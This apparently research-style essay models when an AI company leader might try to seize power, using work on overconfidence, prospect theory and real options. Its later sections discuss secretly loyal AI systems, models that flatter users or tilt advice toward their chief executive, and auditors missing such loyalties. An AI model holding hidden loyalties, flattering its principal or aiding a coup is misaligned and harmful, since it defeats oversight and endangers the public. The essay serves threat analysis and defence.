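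The typical owner in the survey had already been running the business for a year, and Cooper and colleagues point out that people tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it. The survey therefore doesn't show that optimism led the owners to start their businesses. But some distortion begins before people choose. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) trace part of overconfidence to the process of deciding, during which people distort new information, usually in favour of the option already ahead.

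It is also unclear how an error about a likely success carries over to an unlikely one. The owners' average for themselves was 1.37 times their average for similar businesses. If a leader inflated a 4% chance by the same factor, he would estimate 5.5%, still below the threshold. But measured in odds, the owners gave themselves about 4.3 to 1 (8.1 out of 10) and similar businesses about 1.4 to 1 (5.9 out of 10), a threefold difference. If the leader tripled his odds, he would turn a 4% chance into 11%, which is enough for him to try.

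The size of the prize may affect the estimate too. *Most New Businesses Fail, but Mine Won't…Right?*, a study of 1,185 entrepreneurs, found that those who saw a larger gap between the value of an opportunity and what they would give up for it also had higher expectations of success. This is only a correlation, but the formula treats W and p as separate. If the prize in the running example doubles to 2,000, the threshold falls to 5%. If the leader's excitement also raises his estimate from 4% to 6%, he now makes the attempt, although neither change alone would have been enough.

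### Neglecting the competition

In a 1999 paper, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied overconfidence using a laboratory game. Players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on the players' skill at puzzles or trivia. More players entered when skill counted, especially in groups who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter.

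*Overconfidence*, a chapter in an online guide to behavioural economics, explains this as "reference group neglect". The volunteers thought they were good at the task and seemed to forget that their opponents had volunteered for the same reason. A company leader who has beaten many business rivals could make a similar mistake by forgetting that the people guarding the state were also selected for their ability.

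However, people aren't overconfident about everything. The same chapter describes an experiment by Moore and colleagues (2007) in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?* reports three further experiments in which people who rated themselves higher relative to others were more likely to compete.

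Overthrowing a government looks very hard, so this research gives some reason to expect most people to underestimate their chances of success. But powerful AI might make the task look easy to whoever controls the AI. That person could then make the same mistake as the volunteers, by forgetting that the government has AI systems too.

### Overconfident chief executives

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, inferred chief executives' confidence from their personal financial decisions rather than from surveys. They studied 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Many chief executives held stock options, which gave them the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. Their careers and much of their wealth already depended on the company, so a cautious executive would normally cash in valuable options before they expired. Malmendier and Tate classed executives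 who kept such options until the final year as overconfident.

Overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition than other chief executives. If the others had a 10% chance of making one in a given year, an overconfident executive's chance would be about 15.5%. Investors also liked the overconfident executives' deals less. Over the three days around the announcement, their companies' shares lost an average of 0.90%, compared with 0.12% for the others.

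The difference in acquisitions was largest when the company could pay without raising outside money. An overconfident chief executive thinks investors undervalue his company, so he is reluctant to sell them shares to pay for a deal. A leader who needs soldiers and engineers for a coup is similarly restrained, because he has to convince them that it will work. If AI systems could do their jobs, he could act on his own estimate of its chance of success.

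Executives might instead keep their options because they have inside knowledge or like risk. Malmendier and Tate doubt that inside knowledge explains it, because these executives typically lost money by waiting. They also doubt that a taste for risk does, because the executives preferred cash deals and acquisitions that diversified the company. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compares the option measure with personality assessments of 67 people who later ran public companies. As one might expect, those classed as overconfident by the measure scored lower on analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism, but there were only nine of them. Bayat, in *Does CEOs holding of vested options measure overconfidence*, rejects the measure because company and market conditions explain much of when executives cash in their options.

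In *Behavioral CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2015) updated their measure with data from 1996 to 2012. It classed about 40% of chief executives as overconfident, up from about 20% in the older data, though they note that changes in how companies paid executives could explain some of the rise. They also describe a survey that measured beliefs directly by asking finance chiefs for a range they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The return fell within the range only 36% of the time. This is *overprecision*, or too much certainty in an estimate, which differs from optimism because an overprecise leader could be just as unduly sure that a coup would fail.

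### Founders who accept long odds

Overestimating the odds is different from knowingly accepting long odds, and from giving too much weight to a chance one knows to be small. Jeff Bezos has said that he gave Amazon a 30% chance of success when he founded it and warned early investors that they would probably lose their money, but thought it was a good bet anyway. His estimate was still three times the usual rate, since by his own account only about 10% of start-ups succeed.

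A leader who values the prize at 3,000 could know that his chance is only 4% and still make the attempt, since 0.04 × 3,000 = 120. An observer would see no difference between him and the leader who values it at 1,000 and wrongly believes his chance is 12%. Better information would stop the second leader, but the first would go ahead because he already knows his chance.

The odds a leader states may not reveal which of the two he is, because he has reasons to distort them. Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders* reports that founders overestimated by 15% on average, and executives who weren't founders by 27%. The founders were deliberately more cautious because they worried about the long-term consequences of promising too much. A plotter who needs recruits instead has an incentive to overstate his odds, because recruits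 will ask for less if they think the plot is likely to succeed.

A person's willingness to start a company with a 30% chance of success is also weak evidence that he would attempt a coup at the same odds. A founder who fails may lose his savings and several years' work, but he can usually find another job or start another company.

### Little feedback and no agreed comparison

Experience may not correct a leader's optimism. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected sales forecasts from 6,594 American firms in ten rounds over five years, and paid firms that came within 10% of their actual revenue for the next quarter. Only 18% of the forecasts were that close. On average the firms overestimated their sales by 16%, and they also considerably overestimated how precise their forecasts were.

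Bloom and colleagues tried four remedies in randomised trials. Showing owners their recent sales raised the share of accurate forecasts by about two percentage points. Raising the reward to as much as $400 removed about three-quarters of the average optimism, but accuracy improved by only 0.9 points for each additional $100. Neither training owners nor asking them to imagine different scenarios had a measurable effect. No remedy improved the forecasts in later rounds.

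Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, followed about 1,000 firms in Utah and found that owners tended to misremember their past forecasts as accurate, which may help explain why overconfidence persists. When the researchers showed them their errors every month, the owners blamed outside events and stayed just as optimistic. Owners who put more effort into testing their ideas about their business did become less optimistic.

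These were mostly very small firms. Yang and colleagues note that large firms do not overestimate on average, perhaps because, as Bloom and colleagues report, they often employ professional forecasters. The head of a large AI company may therefore be used to accurate forecasts of revenue and computing costs. But he probably could not ask his finance department to check plans for a coup, so he may have to rely on his own judgement about them, as the owner of a small firm does.

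He would also get much less feedback than a shop owner, because he would attempt the seizure only once and learn the result too late to revise his forecast. He might take early successes, such as gaining secret access to a network, as evidence that the rest will work, even if the last steps are the most likely to fail.

A forecaster without feedback would normally start with a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often they succeeded. One possible class is past coups. About half of those attempted since 1950 succeeded, but nearly all relied on soldiers and aimed at a single country. Another is arms manufacturers that turned their weapons on their own state, but Davidson knows of no such cases.

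Nobody has succeeded in a bid for world domination, but an estimate based on past bids still depends on how many are counted. A rule devised by the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds, after n attempts that all failed, at 1 / (n + 2). Someone who counts only three serious attempts gets 20%, while someone who counts 98 gets 1%. A leader who wants to go ahead can therefore get a higher estimate by counting fewer attempts.

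The alternative is to multiply guesses about each stage. *Letter to Heads of AI labs* (2025), an open letter urging them to stop, puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 25%, the chance that the winner of the race then becomes permanent world dictator at 40%, and the chance that a given laboratory head is the winner at 33%. The product is 3.3%. The letter describes these numbers as "non-robust guesswork" and invites readers to substitute their own. A leader who waits until superintelligence has arrived can drop the first factor, which raises his chance to 13%. On the same guesses, then, he would be below the running example's 10% threshold today and above it later. (The letter doesn't separate the chance that he tries from the chance that he succeeds.)

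### The most optimistic leader acts

Even if leaders are accurate on average, the one who acts probably won't be. Suppose five leaders could each attempt a seizure alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging the odds good enough. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, or 41%.

With 20 such leaders, it is 88%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act alone on their own judgement, someone acts more often than the group's combined judgement would support.

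Leaders who try to seize power can overestimate their chance of success even if no leader in the group is biased. Suppose the true chance is 4%, and each leader has a 50% chance of estimating it at 1%, a 40% chance of estimating it at 4% and a 10% chance of estimating it at 19%. These estimates average 4%, but the highest of five independent estimates averages about 10%. If only leaders who estimate 19% make an attempt, everyone who makes one overestimates his chance.

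Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend giving weight to other people's judgement. Suppose a leader starts out thinking that an attempt is equally likely to have a 20% or a 2% chance of success. Anyone who studies the question will reach a favourable conclusion 60% of the time if the chance is 20%, and 10% of the time if it is 2%. The leader reaches a favourable conclusion and raises his estimate from 11% to about 17%. If he then learns that four equally well-informed people studied the question and reached unfavourable conclusions, his estimate should fall to about 5%, and he should abstain.

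In practice he can't ask them without revealing the plot. He can't learn much from their inaction alone, because they may have scruples or may never have considered a coup. He may even take their inaction as a sign that he has seen an opportunity they missed.

The 41% figure assumes that the leaders make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same misleading report, the chance that somebody acts would be 10%, but then all five would act at once. The way companies choose their leaders could raise each leader's 10% chance of a mistake, since Malmendier and Tate cite evidence that overconfident senior executives are more likely to become chief executive.

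A seizure that needs accomplices is less exposed to the curse. If a plot needs five people to judge the odds good enough, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Real plotters would try to persuade one another, so the true figure would be higher. AI that made accomplices unnecessary would remove this protection.

### Whether an AI adviser would correct him

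A capable AI system could be a better adviser than a frightened subordinate. It could list the steps the leader had overlooked, search for comparable cases and tell him that the plan would probably fail. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters still beat the best language models on its forecasting test, but that the models were on course to catch up around the end of 2026. These tests cover subjects like elections and market prices, where a forecaster can learn from many past results, so a good score doesn't show that a system can estimate the chance of an unprecedented coup.

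AI systems can also be *sycophantic*, telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, because it was too flattering. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In their experiments, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were in the right, and rated those answers as better. The experiments were about personal conflicts, but a leader who prefers agreeable answers could also choose an AI adviser that gives them, and the head of an AI company could have the adviser retrained to do so.

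Flattery does the most damage when the leader mistakes it for independent judgement. Suppose he thinks his plan has a 20% chance of being sound. A sound plan would succeed 30% of the time and an unsound one 1% of the time, so he estimates his chance of success at about 7%. His adviser endorses 90% of sound plans, but it also endorses 80% of unsound ones, so its approval should barely raise his estimate, leaving it at about 7%. If he wrongly believes that it endorses only 20% of unsound plans, the same approval will raise his estimate to about 16%, and he will go ahead.

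An honest AI adviser would not always prevent an attempt. It might tell an overly pessimistic leader that his chances were better than he thought, and suggest ways to improve them. An AI with plans of its own could encourage him because his attempt would serve those plans. A system that refused to help plan a coup would avoid both dangers, though the leader might then look for one that would help.

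### Bad bets that people still make

Someone might try to seize power even if every possible attempt would probably fail and ruin whoever made it. Some people may find those odds reassuring, but a failed coup would also harm others, and it doesn't help them that the coup was a bad bet for its leader.

Defences therefore deter a leader only if he knows about them. If a secret safeguard cuts his true chance of success from 12% to 4%, he will still make the attempt, but he is more likely to fail. Announcing the safeguard might deter him, but it could also help him find a way around it. Overconfidence can also prevent a bargain.

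Punishment can deter a moderately overconfident leader because he still thinks he will probably fail. In the running example, a leader who believes his chance of success is 12% abstains once failure is worth less than about −23. If he believes it is 90%, failure has to be worth less than −8,000 to deter him. No punishment can deter a leader who is certain of success, as a third of Cooper and colleagues' business owners were.

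## How losses and small probabilities change the choice

Even a leader who knows his exact chance of success may not weigh it as the formula for p* does. Many people would pay $10 for a 5% chance of winning $100, although the gamble is worth only $5 on average. Many would also refuse an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. *Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed a theory of how people make such choices, without recommending that they choose this way. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters.

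### Gains, losses and decision weights

Prospect theory starts from a *reference point*, usually what a person has now, and treats every outcome as a gain or a loss from there. Suppose the leader in the running example has 100 units of wealth and power. Success would take him to 1,000 and failure to nothing, so he sees a possible gain of 900 and a possible loss of 100. (The units here measure what he would have instead of utility, because the theory has its own rule for turning amounts into value.)

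That rule is the *value function*:

- A gain of x has the value x^0.88.
- A loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88.

The exponent makes each additional unit count for slightly less than the last. The multiplier represents *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The leader's gain of 900 has a value of 398, and his loss of 100 has a value of −129.

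The theory then replaces each probability with a *decision weight*:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. (This γ is unrelated to the γ used earlier for relative risk aversion.) For a 1% chance of a gain, the numerator is 0.01^0.61 = 0.060 and the denominator is 1.09, so the weight is about 5.5%.

| Probability | Weight if it is a gain | Weight if it is a loss |
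|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4% |
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 10% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 90% | 71% | 77% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |

Unlike an overconfident leader, who is mistaken about the odds, a leader with these weights knows that a 1% chance is 1%, but it influences him as much as a 5.5% chance should.

### A leader who is doing well

If the leader makes no attempt, he gains and loses nothing, which has a value of 0. An attempt with a 10% chance of success has a value of

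0.186 × 398 − 0.775 × 129 = −26,

so he abstains. He needs about a 16% chance, whereas someone who valued the units linearly would need only 10%. Loss aversion alone would raise the threshold to 20%, and the curve of the value function raises it further to 25%. The decision weights then bring it back down to 16%.

| Case | p*, linear value | p*, prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10% | 16% |
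| Failure means death (F = −1,000) | 55% | 83% |
| Prize of 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Prize of 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0006% |

Prospect theory therefore predicts that a secure leader will be more cautious when the prize is modest and less cautious when it is enormous. But the last two rows are unreliable. Tversky and Kahneman say the formula is a good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them.

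The result also depends on the reference point. Suppose the leader still has 100 units but has long expected to end up with 500. He then sees his present position as a loss of 400, failure as a loss of 500 and success as a gain of 500, and his threshold falls from 16% to about 4%. A chief executive who has assumed for years that his company will build the first superintelligence might likewise see an ordinary fortune as a loss.

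### How strong the evidence is

Tversky and Kahneman's estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between hypothetical gambles and guaranteed sums of up to $400. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, and considered a 95% chance of losing $100 no worse than losing $84 for certain. As the theory predicts, 22 of the 25 students tended to take risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and to avoid them when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely.

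*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) put 17 questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 comparisons gave the same result as in 1979, though most of the effects were smaller. The exception concerned the *reflection effect*, the tendency of people to avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between losses. This effect was also the least consistent across countries, which weakens the evidence for the part of the theory that matters most for a leader who is losing.

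The replication didn't settle how strong loss aversion is. In 2018 the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence doesn't show that losses generally affect people more than gains. If the secure leader weighed losses and gains equally but otherwise followed prospect theory, his threshold would be about 4.5%, so the theory would push him towards an attempt.

In all these experiments, the researchers told people the odds. People who have to discover the odds for themselves tend to choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. In one experiment they cite, 48% of people who read the odds preferred a 10% chance of winning 32 to a certain gain of 3, compared with only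 20% of people who learned the odds by sampling the options.

Across the studies, the gap was about 20 percentage points when one option was safe, and much smaller when both were risky. The main cause was that people sampled too little. Someone who tries a lottery seven times has a 70% chance of never seeing a prize that comes up 5% of the time. Researchers still disagree about whether people also underweight the rare events they have seen. Ido Erev, who studies these decisions, writes that feedback leads most people to behave as if they believe "it won't happen to me".

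A leader can't learn the odds of a coup through practice, so his response may depend on where he gets them. A chief executive who has spent his life in a stable democracy has never seen a coup succeed there and may ignore the possibility. If an AI adviser then tells him he has a 5% chance, he is relying on a description instead of experience, and may give that 5% the weight a 13% chance deserves. Experience could also make him reckless. If he has broken rules for years without being caught, he may ignore a small chance that the next breach will ruin him.

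### Small sums and large decisions

People's choices in laboratory gambles for a few hundred dollars may be a poor guide to how someone would decide whether to overthrow a government. A plotter would be risking his life, and he would think about the decision for months and might consult advisers.

The best reply is an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata, which Tversky and Kahneman describe, in which students in Beijing earned about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. Even at those stakes, they valued a 5% chance of winning at three times its average payoff. Financial experience doesn't seem to fully correct people's choices either. Tversky and Kahneman tested 156 money managers with hypothetical sums of $25,000 and $75,000, and 53% made a pair of choices that violates expected utility theory.

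The Beijing experiment makes it more plausible that small chances of success would influence a leader too much. It did not test loss aversion at high stakes, because the students could only win. Three months' income is also far less than a leader would risk in a coup, so the numbers 2.25 and 0.61 are at best a rough guide to his behaviour.

If careful thought did bring a leader closer to expected utility, it could make him more likely to try to seize power. Under prospect theory, the secure leader's threshold is a 16% chance of success, so he abstains when his chance is 12%. An adviser who persuaded him to value the units linearly and take the odds at face value would lower his threshold to 10%, and he would go ahead.

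### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who is already losing can have a good reason to take a long shot even if he follows expected utility exactly. Return to the original formula, with W = 1,000 and F = 0, and suppose that his position collapses, so that S falls from 100 to 10. Then

p* = 10 / 1,000 = 1%.

Economists call it *gambling for resurrection* when someone takes a long shot because he has little left to lose.

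Their standard example is a failing bank. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has only $95 million in assets. If it invests safely, its owners get nothing. A gamble has a 10% chance of raising the assets to $150 million and a 90% chance of cutting them to $70 million. The gamble loses $17 million on average but gives the owners a 10% chance of keeping $50 million. The depositors, or whoever insures them, bear the losses.

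Many American savings and loan associations were in this position in the 1980s. High interest rates had made them insolvent, but regulators let them stay open, and many used insured deposits to make risky loans and property investments. The rescue cost taxpayers about $124 billion, though fraud and weak supervision also contributed to the losses. But struggling firms don't always gamble. The economist Joshua Rauh found in 2009 that American companies with weak credit ratings and underfunded pension plans put more of their pension money into safe assets than healthier companies did.

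### Leaders who are losing a war

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to heads of state. In their model, citizens know less than their leader about a war's prospects and don't know how reckless he is, so they have to judge him by results. The threat of dismissal can discourage him from starting a foolish war. But if a war is going badly and he will lose office when it ends, the same threat gives him a reason to keep fighting.

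*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that a leader can have this incentive even when everyone has the same information. In a simplified version of the model, a leader cares only about staying in office, and he stays only if he wins at least half of the disputed territory. If he expects to win 30% and settles for that share, he loses office. A risky strategy with an even chance of winning 60% or nothing has the same average result but gives him a 50% chance of staying. If he expects to win 60%, settling for that share keeps him in office, while an even chance of winning 100% or 20% gives him only a 50% chance of staying. He therefore gambles when he is losing and avoids risk when he is winning, although he has no taste for risk in itself.

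Goemans and Fey illustrate their mechanism with Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. But they thought they would lose a long war and feared that a peace without gains would lead to revolution at home. British leaders expected to win and offered terms they knew Germany would reject. Because the case is an illustration, it isn't evidence of how often leaders gamble in this way.

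The punishment a leader expects after defeat matters too. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose power and be exiled, jailed or killed even after a moderate defeat, so they had little reason to accept one. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders are more willing to make concessions when losing office has milder consequences, and found that this helped predict which kinds of non-democratic regime went to war.

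Britain's arrest of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in 1998 provides a further test, because it showed other leaders that exile might not protect them from prosecution. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found that before the arrest, leaders responsible for atrocities were no less likely than others to go into exile. Afterwards they were less likely to, and civil wars under them lasted longer.

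### An AI company leader in trouble

A chief executive who lost the race to build advanced AI would usually be less desperate than this. Even if his board dismissed him, he would still be rich and free. If S fell from 100 to 80, his threshold would fall only from 10% to 8%. He might gamble at much lower odds if he saw losing control of the company as losing everything, or if he still measured his position against the future he had expected.

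A leader whose position has collapsed may still have more to lose. If S is 10 but a failed seizure means prison, valued at −500, p* is still 34%. As with fear of a rival, a fall in S makes a seizure with a small chance of success attractive only when failure would leave him hardly worse off than he already expects to be.

Prosecution can create that situation. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of going to prison for fraud, which he values at −500, and a 20% chance of keeping his present life, which he values at 100. Then S is −380. If he also values a failed seizure at −500, his threshold is 120 / 1,500 = 8%. If the punishment for a failed seizure is harsher and he values it at −1,000, the threshold rises to 31%. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to keep the penalty for trying to seize power clearly harsher than the penalty for ordinary crimes.

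A government could also offer the leader a way out, such as a plea deal that let him keep some of his wealth. If this raised S from −380 to −100, and failure were still worth −500, his threshold would rise from 8% to 27%. But leaders who expected such deals would have less reason to obey the law in the first place.

### The laggard and the front-runner

The leader with the strongest reason to gamble is often not the one most likely to succeed. The head of a failing AI company may have little to lose, but he has weaker systems, less money and staff who are leaving. The head of the leading company is far better equipped, but he already has a pleasant life and a promising future without a coup. The table shows how this might work, with W = 1,000 and F = 0.

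| Leader | S | p* | Chance of success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate laggard | 10 | 1% | 0.5% | Abstain |
| Secure front-runner | 300 | 30% | 20% | Abstain |
| Front-runner facing ruin | 10 | 1% | 20% | Attempt |

The third case is probably uncommon, because the success that makes a leader capable also tends to make him secure. But a front-runner can lose his position for reasons unrelated to the quality of his AI, such as a criminal charge or a dispute with his board. If he had a 5% chance of such a crisis each year, he would have a 23% chance of at least one in five years. Most leaders would presumably respond by hiring lawyers rather than by trying to seize power. Heads of state can also have both the motive and the means, since a president who expects to be prosecuted after leaving office commands the army until he leaves.

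A laggard may also get better AI systems. If leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, a company in second or third place could soon have systems as powerful as the leader has today. This would raise its chief executive's chance of success only if the government's defences improved more slowly. A desperate laggard might also steal a better system, though he would have to get it running before anyone noticed.

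Dismissing a front-runner could be especially dangerous if he had time to act between hearing the news and losing access to his company's systems. Suppose he would have a 20% chance of seizing power with that access and a 0.5% chance without it. If the board cut off his access before telling him, an attempt would not be worthwhile for him even if a 1% chance of success were enough to justify one. This precaution would fail if he had already made the systems secretly loyal to him.

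## Covert preparation as an option to seize power later

If a company's AI systems are already secretly loyal to its leader when the board dismisses him, he must have made them loyal while he was still secure. An attempt to seize power would probably have been a bad bet then, and he may not have intended one. The formula for p* compares trying now with never trying, so it leaves out the option of preparing quietly and deciding later.

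### Paying for the right to decide later

Economists call such an arrangement a *real option*. Taking a smaller step now gives someone the right, but not the obligation, to take a larger one later. In *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (1995), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give the example of a drug company considering spending $15 million on research. The drug would bring in $90 million on average, and the factory to make it would cost $40 million, $80 million or $120 million, with equal probability. The average profit before the cost of the research is therefore $10 million, so the research looks like a waste of money.

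But the research would also reveal what the factory will cost, and the company could stop if the cost is $120 million. Its profit before paying for the research would then be $50 million, $10 million or nothing, which averages $20 million, so the research is worth its price. If the company could also wait to find out whether the drug would bring in $50 million or $130 million, the average would rise to $26.7 million.

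The gain comes from uncertainty. If the factory were certain to cost $80 million and bring in $90 million in revenue, the company would learn nothing useful from the research and would lose $5 million by doing it.

### What preparation is worth

Preparing for a seizure works in a similar way. Let

- c be the cost of preparing,
- d the chance that someone discovers the preparation,
- L what the leader loses if they do,
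- q the chance that conditions later favour an attempt, and
- G how much better an attempt would then be than abstaining.

If discovery ends the plan, the value of preparing is

(1 − d) × q × G − c − d × L.

Take the running example, with W = 1,000, F = 0 and S = 100, and suppose that an attempt today has a 4% chance of success. It is worth 40, so the leader abstains. Preparation costs 2, and there is a 5% chance that someone discovers it and he loses the 100 he already has. There is also a 10% chance that conditions will later allow an attempt with a 30% chance of success, which would be worth 300, or 200 more than abstaining. Preparing is then worth

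0.95 × 0.10 × 200 − 2 − 0.05 × 100 = 19 − 2 − 5 = 12.

A leader who would be foolish to attempt a seizure today therefore gains by preparing for one. Although his overall chance of ending up in power falls from 4% to just under 3% (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.30), his risk of ruin falls much further. An attempt today would ruin him 96% of the time. If he prepares and waits, discovery or a failed attempt will ruin him only about 12% of the time, and most of the time he will simply keep his present life.

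An investor who buys an option can lose only what it cost, as Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains. The leader pays 2 but can lose another 100, so other people can make his option worthless by watching him more closely. Its value is zero when

(1 − d) × 20 − 2 − 100d = 0

18 = 120d

d = 15%.

The length of his wait also matters. If the 5% is a yearly risk, his chance of discovery is 14% over three years and 19% over four, so keeping the secret would be worth the risk for three years but not for four.

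### Why a prepared leader might still wait

The option to seize power later can also be a reason to delay an attempt. Pindyck describes a firm that can spend $800 to build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

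A leader who has prepared without being caught has a 10% chance of gaining 200, which is worth 20. An attempt today would use up that chance. If today's opportunity won't last, the attempt has to be worth more than 120 instead of 100, and his threshold rises from 10% to 12%. If the same opportunity would still be there later, he should hold out for the 30% chance. (This ignores the risk that someone discovers him while he waits.)

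Pindyck notes that firms sometimes can't delay an investment, for instance when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. A leader who fears a rival's coup is in much the same position.

### Secretly loyal AI systems

The clearest public example of preparation is the secretly loyal AI that Forethought warns about. Such an AI might behave properly for years, and the person it serves might never call on it.

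In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but expected this to become easier as AI systems took over AI research, because fewer people would be watching. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, lists company executives among the people such a system might serve. It reports that secret loyalties can already be demonstrated in openly available models, and that auditors who can test a model only from outside may miss them. Such demonstrations still fall far short of a system that could help someone take over a country.

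A leader could also acquire the option unintentionally. Forethought points out that executives and heads of state have everyday reasons to want AI that does what they say. If those everyday benefits justify the expense of obedient AI and nobody considers it misconduct, the option adds no expense and no risk from discovery, so in the example it is worth the full 20.

Some loyalty may even appear without anyone planting it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight frontier models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and paid off later. Over 5,757 trials, the models appeared to tilt their advice towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. Favouring an executive's bonus is far less serious than helping him overthrow a government, but this tendency makes planted loyalty harder to recognise,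 because an auditor who finds a model favouring its boss can't assume that someone made it do so.

### Why a leader might not prepare

An option worth 12 adds little to a life worth 100, so a modest risk of exposure can outweigh it. If the leader needed help from three engineers, and each added an independent 5% chance of exposure to the original 5%, the total chance would be about 19% and he would do better not to start.

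He might also lose more than he has now if he is discovered. A rival who found out might strike first, or prosecutors might treat the preparation as an attempted coup. If he would lose 340 instead of 100, preparing is no longer worthwhile even with a 5% chance of being caught.

Lawmakers could impose such a loss by punishing preparation itself. The current penalty may be much lighter, because Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal and would need its own prohibition. If a leader who was discovered lost only 20, perhaps through brief embarrassment and a smaller bonus, the chance of discovery would have to reach 45% before preparing stopped being worthwhile.

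Another objection is that hardly anyone thinks of treachery as an option whose value can be estimated. Business people do seem to act on option values they haven't calculated. Dixit and Pindyck suggest that managers sense the value of waiting, citing a 1987 study in which economist Lawrence Summers found that companies required an average return of 17% before they would invest, when the interest rate was about 4%. *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies* (2003) found, from a large sample of patents, that drug companies' research spending was consistent with the same logic. But those managers choose investments as part of their job, while a leader who has never considered a coup isn't watching for a good moment to attempt one.

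A given scruple is more likely to deter the leader from preparing than from attempting to seize power. If deceiving his colleagues would lower the leader's utility by more than 12 units, he won't prepare, but the same distaste would barely affect his decision about an attempt worth 200 units more than abstaining. Preparation may also trouble his conscience less, because he doesn't have to hurt anyone yet and can tell himself that he only wants protection against a hostile board or a reckless president. That excuse may make preparation more common than attempts, though there is no data on either among the heads of AI companies.

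### What audits and whistleblowers change

Other people can discourage preparation by making discovery more likely, increasing the loss from discovery, or punishing failed attempts more harshly. The table shows how far each measure alone would have to go to reduce the option's value to zero. In the original example, the chance of discovery is 5%, the loss is 100 and F is 0.

| Case | Chance of discovery | Loss if discovered | Value of a failed attempt |
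|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15% | 340 | −180 |
| Favourable conditions give a 90% chance of success | 43% | 1,480 | about −7,300 |
| The prize is worth 10,000 | 74% | 5,470 | about −4,000 |

(In the last row, the leader's chance of success today has to be below 1%, or he would already prefer an attempt to abstaining.)

In the original example, the prospect of prison after a failed attempt, valued at −500, would be more than enough to deter him. But the threat loses most of its deterrent effect when preparation makes success likely, because only one attempt in ten then fails. It also works only if the government can still punish him. An audit can stop the plan before he attempts it, and it costs far less than putting down a coup.

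The audit also doesn't have to be very good, at least in the original example. If it caught only 11% of the preparations that other checks missed, it would raise the chance of discovery from 5% to just over 15%. But it deters the leader only if he takes it seriously. If he thinks the chance of discovery is a third of what it really is, the true chance has to reach 45% to deter him. Companies can announce that they audit for secret loyalties without revealing the details of the tests.

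According to the LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), auditors looking for secret loyalties have an advantage over auditors looking for AI systems with unintended goals of their own. Only a limited number of people could benefit from a secret loyalty, so auditors can test for loyalty to each by name. Perhaps 25 people deserve close attention, or 500 to 2,000 counting every insider with the necessary access. Catching someone once may also end the threat from that person, since the company can dismiss them and the authorities can prosecute them, although this works better against a researcher than against a founder who controls the board.

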